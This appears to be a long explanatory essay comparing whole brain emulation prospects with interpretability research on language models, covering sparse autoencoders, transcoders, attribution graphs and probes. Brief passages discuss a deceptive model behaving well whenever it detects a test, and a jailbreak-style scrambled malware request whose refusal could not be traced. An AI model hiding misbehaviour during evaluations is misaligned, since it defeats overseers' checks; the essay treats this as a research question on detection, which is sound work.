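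Schons also reports that estimates for the mouse have fallen. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million could be enough, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

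A working emulation would cost more. Schons's optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s, assuming scientists first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. He estimates that a human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so the lower figure for a whole emulation depends on prices continuing to fall.

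In May 2026, the Allen Institute also described human emulation as probably a few decades away. Its article draws on the report that Schons led and an Allen Institute scientist co-wrote, so it is not independent support. The table compares these forecasts with Markram's.

| Forecast | Year made | Date for a human brain | Condition or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | before 2050 | if Blue Brain's level of detail is enough |
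| Markram | 2009 | 2019 | missed |
| Sandberg | 2014 | 50% chance before 2064 | if emulation is possible at all |
| Schons | 2026 | late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | if a small animal succeeds first |

The optimistic date for emulating a human brain has hardly changed since 2008, even though scanning has improved enormously. Forecasts for small animals have also been poor, including a near-certain prediction of a complete worm simulation by 2020. These errors are a good reason to give more weight to the later end of Schons's range.

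Powerful AI will probably come much sooner. The LessWrong author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human-level ability in most intellectual work, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. AI progress during 2026 gives no reason to push that forecast back. Schons began studying emulation in the hope of reducing the risks of advanced AI, but became less certain of this motive because AI was advancing so quickly.

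Emulated researchers would also be expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the same work would cost 40 times as much as a person's. The true cost may be higher, because the model's data would occupy 3–5 petabytes by the essay's estimate. At 80 gigabytes per chip, holding that data would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips unless engineers could compress it.

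Emulation could still matter if governments paused AI development after reaching AGI and used existing AI to help build emulations. The essay's author thinks this would take six months at the very least, and more likely over a year. To judge whether earlier research would help, the author supposes that the pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, that emulations take *T* months to build and that earlier research saves Δ months. The research makes the difference only if the pause collapses during the months saved. The probability of this is approximately:

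hΔe^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The author guesses that spending $100 million before AGI would save 0.3 months. With T = 12, that gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The saving is very uncertain, but even three months would give only about 9%, and both figures assume that a pause happens. The author estimates about a 1% chance that there will be a pause and that emulations would be useful during it.

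### Would partial success speed up dangerous AI?

Scientists who try to emulate a whole brain will learn to emulate parts of it first. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that the effort might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's organisation but doesn't copy it closely enough to be an emulation. It could have some of the brain's abilities without a person's values.

The risk depends heavily on learning rules. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, AI developers could use the discovery at once, while the emulation project might still need decades to scan a person. The project could avoid studying how synapses change, but then its emulations could not learn and would be of little use as researchers. Kording and colleagues say their proposed research could reveal the brain's rules for changing synapses, although they are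 unsure whether this would help AI.

Keeping an emulation project's dangerous findings secret would be hard, because the project would need many specialists over many years, and a method for copying a whole brain would also work on a useful piece of one. Current proposals favour openness anyway. Kording and colleagues, for example, want their data and methods to be a community resource.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics looks beneficial despite such concerns. A connectome does not by itself reveal the rules by which connections change with learning, though it would help anyone trying to discover them. It could be more useful for studying the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes looks for the circuits behind human social instincts. AI developers could in principle use knowledge of those circuits to build systems that care about people.

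The harm from emulation research may be small because the field is small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress, and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. But the estimate is an average, which could include a small chance of an important discovery. That chance would grow with the much larger budgets needed for emulation to arrive in time.

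### AI as a tool for mapping brains

Supporters can reply that AI progress also brings emulation closer. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, checks automatic tracings of neurons. It uses a neural network, trained on thousands of human-verified neurons, to assess whether joining two fragments would produce something that looks like a real neuron. Schons reports that this reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That reduction would cut the Wellcome Trust's estimate of proofreading costs for the mouse from $7–21 billion to roughly $90–260 million.

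Chemistry has contributed as much as software. In expansion microscopy, researchers use a polymer to swell brain tissue up to 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. They can also stain particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly cannot distinguish. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which appears as a distinct colour and makes the neuron easier to follow.

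But AI cannot speed up every step equally. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a hypothetical project that cuts a human brain into 1.2 million blocks, each needing four or five days of soaking, swelling, staining and imaging. Finishing in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Experiments on learning rules would also have to wait one to three months for lab-grown neurons to mature. Schons likewise doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. AI would therefore have to speed up brain mapping more than it speeds up AI research itself, which seems unlikely.

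### Predicting activity from molecules

Kording and colleagues propose a machine-learning system that would use images of tissue with labelled molecules to predict the model parameters missing from these maps. They call it a compiler, after the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run. It would give a range of likely values for each parameter, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single value because synapses that look alike can behave differently.

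Because the compiler would learn how individual synapses and parts of neurons work, researchers could model a brain without first recording from all of it. This is especially important for humans, because scientists can image a donated brain but cannot ethically perform most experiments on a living one.

The team distinguishes its proposal from Blue Brain. In its view, Blue Brain mostly produced modelling tools, while the field still lacked shared measurements that could determine the models' parameters. The team would collect those measurements first and treat the simulations as replaceable. It would also publish its tests before seeing the results. For instance, the compiler might have to predict how a synapse responds to a drug absent from its training data, or how a circuit's activity changes when researchers stimulate some of its cells.

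The paper draws less directly on the Human Brain Project. It warns that announcements without agreed tests invite justified scepticism, citing coverage of Eon's virtual fly and an interview with the director of *In Silico* about Markram and the project.

Kording and colleagues list many ways the compiler could fail. Small errors in each synapse might add up across a circuit, and preserved tissue may not show what a cell was doing shortly before death. Changes that unfold over hours may depend on chemistry that images don't capture. This gap is especially serious for the plan to copy trusted people, because such changes affect how a person learns and develops. Nobody knows how many experiments would be enough to fill it. The LessWrong essay estimates that a million measurements of how neurons change would cost around $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

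### Small animals first

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would record an animal's neural activity, map the same animal's wiring and molecules, and test which details improve a model's predictions. Meanwhile, engineers would develop cheaper scanning and better computers for emulating mammals. Schons thinks an emulation of an animal with under a million neurons could be built for about $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions.

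Part of this work has begun. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In March 2025 the researchers released ZAPBench, a public test that compares how well models predict the fish's neural activity.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating a simple animal such as the worm first, then an insect or snail, a small mammal, a large mammal and finally a person. The following year, Markram promised a simulated human brain, and the European Union later funded the Human Brain Project to pursue that goal, although nobody had emulated even a worm. Working in stages lets funders see a result before paying for something larger, but the contest behind the project did not let them do this.

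Zanichelli and colleagues also want new kinds of organisation. A focused research organisation, such as E11 Bio, employs scientists and engineers to build a particular tool or dataset that many laboratories need but none could easily produce alone. This model could help projects like the worm simulations, which were held back because they had little money and needed skills that no single laboratory had. Giving the organisation a narrow task should also make it harder to change the goal quietly, as happened with Blue Brain, if someone outside the organisation checks the results.

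The new approach does less to prevent exaggerated promises. Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend specialised startups, which have to attract investors. The startup Eon called its virtual fly a real uploaded animal, although the simulation left out the fly's nerve cord.

Successfully emulating a fly would show that researchers could copy an insect's responses and perhaps some of its memories, but the safety plan needs evidence about subtler traits that take longer to show. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested using large mammals to find out how well emulation preserves individuality, memory and skills. Even if an emulated dog still recognised its owner, that would provide little evidence about whether an emulated person would stay honest after years of thinking faster than everyone else.

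## Reverse-engineering AI models part by part: methods and results, 2020–2026

Emulating a brain requires data that scientists mostly don't have. Ambitious interpretability, the other bottom-up plan for safe AI, has never had that problem, because researchers can inspect and change any part of an artificial network. They have explained how language models do some particular things, but not how any large model works as a whole.

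### Features and circuits

Chris Olah and colleagues set out the programme in *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about networks that recognise images. They proposed that a network consists of features, each responding to a recognisable property of the input, such as a curve or a wheel. Connected features form circuits, which carry out steps of the computation. In one example, a neuron (a unit of the network) detected cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels.

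They also speculated that the same features and circuits would recur in different networks. This matters because developers replace their models often, and a catalogue covering only one model would soon be out of date. The best support comes from a simple circuit called an induction head, which researchers have found in many language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the induction head predicts "Sally". There is much less evidence that complicated circuits recur.

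Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to each token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token.

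In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced one circuit by hand in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a number above 11. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains their finding that certain MLP neurons work together to make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely. This is a real explanation, but it covers a very narrow ability in a model that is tiny by current standards, and Goodfire describes the mechanism as only partially reverse-engineered.

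### Three features in two dimensions

Tracing circuits neuron by neuron is hard when a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Anthropic's 2022 *Toy Models of Superposition* studied this in very small networks.

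Suppose a network has to store three features using only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between them:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−½, √3/2),  w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Let *x* list how active the three features are, and let *W* be the matrix whose columns are these directions. The network stores *h* and then tries to recover the features as *x′*:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh)

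If only the first feature is active, *x* is (1, 0, 0) and *h* is (1, 0). Multiplying *h* by Wᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, the result is (1, −0.5, −0.5). Researchers call the −0.5 that the first feature adds to each of the others interference. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the interference here, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly.

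If the first two features are active together, the result before ReLU is (0.5, 0.5, −1), so the network recovers each at half its true strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and *h* is zero.

Superposition therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%. In the toy models, networks whose features were often active represented each of the most important features in its own dimension and left out the rest.

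### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores its features in superposition, researchers need a way to separate them. Sparse autoencoders try to do this with a large dictionary of features. For a model's activity *h*, the standard form is:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first equation, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, which are the columns of W_d. The constants bₑ and b_d shift the results. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the loss *L*. The first term of *L* penalises differences between the original activity and the reconstruction. The second term penalises using features, and λ sets how strongly.

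The second term is necessary because many combinations of features can produce the same activity. In the example above, the three directions add up to zero, so the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both give *h* = (1, 0). Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes feature values too small. For a single feature with a true value of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, or 0.95 when λ is 0.1. A heavier penalty gives simpler descriptions but less accurate reconstructions.

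Anthropic first applied the method to a one-layer language model in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. They trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the activity in one middle layer. They found that features could respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. Changing a feature's activity also changed what the model wrote. When Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing the bridge into its answers.

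The experiment showed that the method works on production models, but the team chose the dictionary size of 34 million, so that number is not a count of the concepts in Claude. An autoencoder also does not label its features, so researchers usually name each one after the texts that activate it most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features this way gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" has nothing to do with the bridge.

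Another difficulty is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. They tried averaging the model's activity over a whole turn of the conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were mostly about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, because they lose details such as exact phrases.

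### Tracing the steps to an answer

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so the circuit between two features is too large to study. They explored transcoders, which use a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input, instead of reconstructing its activity, as a sparse autoencoder does. Researchers can then follow the features and ignore the neurons.

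Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to all of a model's MLPs at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the model's activity at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wₑˡ hˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ W_d^(k→l) aᵏ, for all layers k ≤ l

Here hˡ is the model's activity at layer *l*, aˡ lists the activity of that layer's features, and ŷˡ is the predicted output of the layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training again penalises errors and active features, but the penalty on a feature levels off as its activity grows, which reduces the distortion described above.

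The team then replaced the model's MLPs with the transcoder. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. The team had left out prompts that were easy for the original model, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measure the transcoder's error at each layer and add it back in. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The corrections guarantee that the resulting model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

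With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple arithmetic:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

A feature's total input is the sum of these effects, so researchers can list everything that contributed to it. They draw the effects as an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. Removing the less important features makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

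Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it works out the state first.

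They also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. Suppressing them at that point changed the line's last word, but suppressing them later had no effect. The team found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined. For sums such as 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that one group of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another in effect stores the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

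Lindsey and colleagues selected these successes. They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What the traces leave out

Ameisen and colleagues are unusually frank about the method's failures. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the best one on the research model. This error appears in a graph as nodes that influence other features but have no explanation. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work because people who attack a model often use strange inputs like this.

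Copying the attention patterns causes another gap. When Claude correctly chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it answered B because features marked B as the correct option. The graph did not show how Claude identified 1945 as the right date, because attention carried out that step.

The transcoder may also reach the same result as the original model in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the original model. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influenced another. The team also applied the same disturbances to the transcoder and the original. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The errors grew considerably over more layers.

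The hand-traced GPT-2 circuit offers another check. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and traced the sentence about the war that began in 1711. Several of the relevant features it found promote large numbers. The most influential of these promoted numbers above about 60 regardless of the starting year, including 62 when the war began in 1790, whereas the neurons found in 2023 adjust their effect to the starting year. Other features responded only to a narrow range of starting years. The two methods seem to divide the same computation into different parts.

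Later work has partly filled the gap on attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The team found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, which stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%. They had found the cause of a behaviour and reversed it, although only for a simple type of question.

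Predicting what a feature will do remains difficult. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both respond to text about the colour green. Suppressing one made Claude say that grass is red. Suppressing the other, which turned out to concern the numerical codes programmers use for colours, made no difference. The team assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked another Claude model to pick out the one in each group that would change the answer to a given prompt. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), with random guessing averaging 0.5. When given only the texts that most activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. When it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it affects, the score improved to 0.355.

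### Probes and sparse weights

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can use a much simpler tool. A linear probe is a small classifier that they train on labelled examples of a model's activity:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The probe multiplies the activity *h* by learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. The function σ then turns the result into a probability *p*, for instance that a user intends harm. The probe doesn't show how the model produced that activity.

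In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using the model's original activity detected harmful intent better than probes using features from sparse autoencoders, especially on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. This was partly because an autoencoder discards some information when it rewrites the activity. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

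The result is good evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but it is less relevant to using them for discovery. An autoencoder might reveal a feature that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it can find only what its makers have labelled.

OpenAI tried making the model itself simpler. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described transformers they had trained with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. They then removed the parts a model did not need for a given task. For simple coding tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of mark that opened it, they found small circuits that people could follow from start to finish.

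These are some of the most complete explanations of circuits in trained language models. However, the sparse models are much less efficient than ordinary ones, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit found in a sparse model also may not explain how an ordinary model with the same ability works.

### Have neurons been readable all along?

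In 2026 some researchers began to doubt that networks need untangling at all. Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced superposition with a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that this interpretation was mistaken and that no later part of the network reads the car feature from the dog neurons. He also reports that almost none of the neurons in the image model's last layer were interpretable, but that 99–100% were after he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data.

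He thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs have grown from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Earlier estimates were much lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Part of the difference may come from what counts as one job, which he acknowledges affects the exact share.

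Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model, for instance, promotes the name John for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though most of these represented related concepts.

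They used the Jacobian lens to read the neurons' contributions. This tool shows which concepts a model represents partway through its layers by averaging, over many examples, how small changes at a layer affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's papers, the company found that Claude can report on only a small set of its representations and much more of its processing is automatic. A lens may therefore reveal an important concept without explaining most of the computation.

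These findings weaken the claim that superposition makes the neurons of large models unreadable, although the toy models show that superposition can occur. After six years, researchers still disagree about which parts a bottom-up account should start from.

### How much can researchers explain?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the best current measurements of individual neurons. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This suggests that a small share of the activations accounts for most of the model's predictive accuracy, though an average can hide larger damage to particular abilities.

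AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron under study does. Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron, which made the model worse, and had another model simulate the neuron's activity from the description alone. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. This procedure is close to a test Leo Gao proposed, in which predicted activations replace real ones.

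The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Model | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same next token after replacing all MLPs (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer research model | 50% of harder prompts | how attention works |
| The same test (Goodfire) | GPT-2 Small | 59% of tokens | how attention works |
| Prompts with satisfying insight (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% | most of the mechanism, even in successes |
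| Damage repaired by simulating a neuron (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% of what was repairable | weak activations, and how errors add up across neurons |

These figures don't measure how much of a whole model anyone understands. The 73% figure is the strongest because it comes from testing written explanations by their effect on the model. But small errors in many simulated neurons could add up, much as the transcoder's errors grew from layer to layer.

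Size has been the easiest of the four things for such a project to achieve. Dictionaries have tens of millions of features, but that number is weak evidence of how well anyone understands them. Reproducing behaviour matters less here than it does for brains, because researchers can always run the original model. It is mainly useful for showing how much an explanation has missed, which is a lot when a replacement model's next token differs from the original's half the time.

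Perturbation experiments have produced better results. Researchers correctly predicted that replacing a model's Texas features with California features would make it answer Sacramento, and that suppressing a refusal feature would restore correct answers. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a feature. But they mostly test one mechanism at a time, and the predictions become less accurate further from the change.

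Researchers have usable explanations of small systems and of particular behaviours in large ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, November 2026) gave a complete account of how toy transformers use two kinds of circuit to adapt to patterns in their input. The closest equivalent for a commercial model is an account of a single behaviour, such as how the harmful framing affects Claude's answers.

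An attribution graph covers only one input, but a complete account of a model would have to hold for every input. Researchers could in principle read such an account from the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. But many of these weights seem to be interference. They connect features that never act together in practice, as a by-product of fitting many connections into a limited number of dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes ongoing work on identifying such weights in a one-layer transformer, so that researchers could remove them and leave only the real circuits. An earlier note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread suggested that a complete account may be possible only if researchers can ignore these weights.

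## Do the lessons from brain simulation apply to AI models?

Interpretability researchers can explain some of what a large model does but not the whole model, and neuroscientists are in much the same position with brains. Both fields may therefore face the same obstacle. Peter Park, whose background is in biology and social science, argued that they do in his 2022 post *The limited upside of interpretability*. Beren Millidge, who had worked in neuroscience and expected AI models to be much easier to understand, wrote a detailed reply.

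### Park's argument from ecology

Park relied on computational irreducibility, an idea that Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* traces mainly to Stephen Wolfram. A system is computationally irreducible if no simpler calculation can predict what it will do, so you have to let it run to find out. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position in a million years without working through every moment in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a forest. The species interact in too many ways and create new conditions for one another, and nobody can list in advance which features of the environment will matter. Park thought brains were irreducible for the same reasons, and that very capable AI systems acting in the world would be too.

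If Park was right, researchers could not use a model's circuits to forecast its behaviour with little computation. They would learn more by running the model in a secure test environment, much as virologists study dangerous viruses in sealed laboratories. He still thought rough predictions were possible, just as an ecologist can say roughly which species a forest will contain without knowing which tree will fill a gap in the canopy. He expected such predictions about AI to come from simple theories, such as game theory, and to be limited in scope.

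He cited the Human Brain Project as a cautionary tale, believing it had failed because brains are irreducible. Irreducibility doesn't explain the failure, because it rules out only shortcuts, and a detailed simulation is not one. If a brain is irreducible, the only way to predict what it will do is to run an accurate copy. The project could not build an accurate copy of a brain because it lacked the measurements, and its leaders had never agreed on how to tell whether a copy was right.

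Other readers questioned whether irreducibility mattered for safety. One of them, Erik, used the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that beats every human. Anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its next move without running it. Similarly, researchers might be able to learn whether an AI is deceiving them without predicting everything it does. They might find a computation that checks whether the model is being tested, change the result, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. Simply running the model would be a poor substitute, because a deceptive model would behave well whenever it detected a test.

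Another commenter replied that this would catch only dangers that are visible inside the model. An AI could also cause harm through long chains of interaction with the rest of the world, and nobody could predict that harm from its weights. This is a real limit, but it applies to almost any test of a model before release. A third objection was that the idea of irreducibility treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Chemists can predict new cases well with simplified models, while ecologists mostly can't, and nobody knew which group interpretability researchers would resemble.

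Park conceded much of this. He agreed that knowing a system's goals would allow useful predictions, but doubted that researchers could learn to read those goals from its internals fast enough to make advanced AI safe. He also asked his critics why anyone should expect to succeed with AI after failing with brains.

### Six advantages over neuroscience

Millidge answered by listing things that AI researchers have and neuroscientists don't. The table shows the problem each one would have solved for brain simulation.

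| AI researchers have | Brain researchers' problem | Does the advantage remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| the exact computation graph: what each unit does and how the units connect | Blue Brain had to infer its wiring, and the worm's map does not show what a connection does | yes; with the weights, it is enough to run a perfect copy |
| the learning algorithm | nobody knows the brain's learning rules, so most models leave learning out | partly; developers can repeat the training, but the algorithm does not show what the model learned |
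| the training data | nobody has a record of everything an animal has experienced | partly; there is too much data for anyone to read |
| identical copies of a model | Blue Brain combined cells from many rats, and even worms differ in their synapses | yes for one model, but not for the next |
| exact readings of every weight and activation | researchers can record only some of most animals' neurons at once | yes for measuring, but not for interpreting the measurements |
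| exact changes to any part | stimulating neurons is slow and often imprecise | mostly; researchers can test any explanation, but must think of it first |

These advantages also make research faster. Millidge described a typical interpretability experiment as loading a model, changing something precisely and looking at the result. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice, then record a small and noisy sample of their neurons. Erik added that AI researchers can watch a network change throughout training and design networks that are easier to interpret. According to He and colleagues, real neurons may respond differently when an experimenter repeats the same trial, whereas engineers can control the randomness in an artificial network.

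AI researchers have nearly everything Blue Brain lacked, but they need an explanation of the model rather than a working copy. The closest precedent is the microprocessor study, in which complete data and perfect control were not enough to explain the chip. The methods are similar too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis in brain imaging. But AI researchers use exact interventions much better than the microprocessor study did. For example, they changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing its Texas features.

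Knowing the learning algorithm and the data is less informative than it sounds. He and colleagues give the example of networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. The engineers knew exactly how they had trained the networks and on which pictures, but only later experiments on the networks' behaviour revealed that the networks relied heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape.

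Millidge also doubted that the neuroscience failures showed much about method. He had no experience of Blue Brain, but thought it might be an ordinary case of mismanagement, hype and overoptimistic goals. Another commenter made the same point about the Human Brain Project. Mismanagement explains that project's crisis much better than it explains why nobody has emulated a brain. Three executives controlled the project's money, and it lost 18 laboratories when they decided to drop cognitive neuroscience. But OpenWorm also stalled, though it had no large budget to fight over and no powerful executive. It stalled mainly because nobody had measured how the worm's neurons work, and better managers could not have supplied those measurements.

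Millidge was right that one famous failure is weak evidence about a whole field. Neuroscience kept advancing, and two years after the exchange, researchers used the measured connections between a fly's neurons to predict how those neurons behave.

### Assumptions that full access does not remove

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that bottom-up research has assumptions of its own, although supporters sometimes present it as a way to avoid being misled by theories. Researchers must decide which parts to study, which inputs to try, which changes to make and which responses to count. If they do not state these choices, nobody can test them. Projects to map the brain's connections disappointed some neuroscientists for this reason, and also because a brain circuit rarely corresponds to a single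 mental function.

Choosing the wrong level of description is one such mistake. Interpretability researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons, then in directions that combine many neurons, and in 2026 some returned to single neurons. Vilas and colleagues observe that researchers often choose a level because earlier studies used it. A better reason would be that the parts at that level match the steps of a plausible algorithm.

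Their main example is factual recall. Researchers found that certain middle layers of a GPT model carry information about facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Later work showed that finding where a fact is stored does not reliably tell an engineer where an edit will correct it if it is wrong.

Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers had found a place without working out what happens there. They recommend first defining the task, which is to supply a fact's attribute (Paris) when given its subject (France) and relation (capital). The next step is to propose an algorithm. In one candidate, the model raises the scores of words associated with the subject and of words associated with the relation, adds the scores together, and picks the word with the highest total.

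A simplified example shows why the algorithm matters. Suppose "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "Rome". The totals are 5 for Paris, 3 for euro and 2 for Rome, so the model answers "Paris". If an engineer who wants it to answer "Rome" finds the part that links France to Paris and halves its effect, Paris still wins with 3.5 points. If the engineer removes the link altogether, the model answers "euro". The part does help produce the answer, but to make the right edit, the engineer also has to know how the scores combine.

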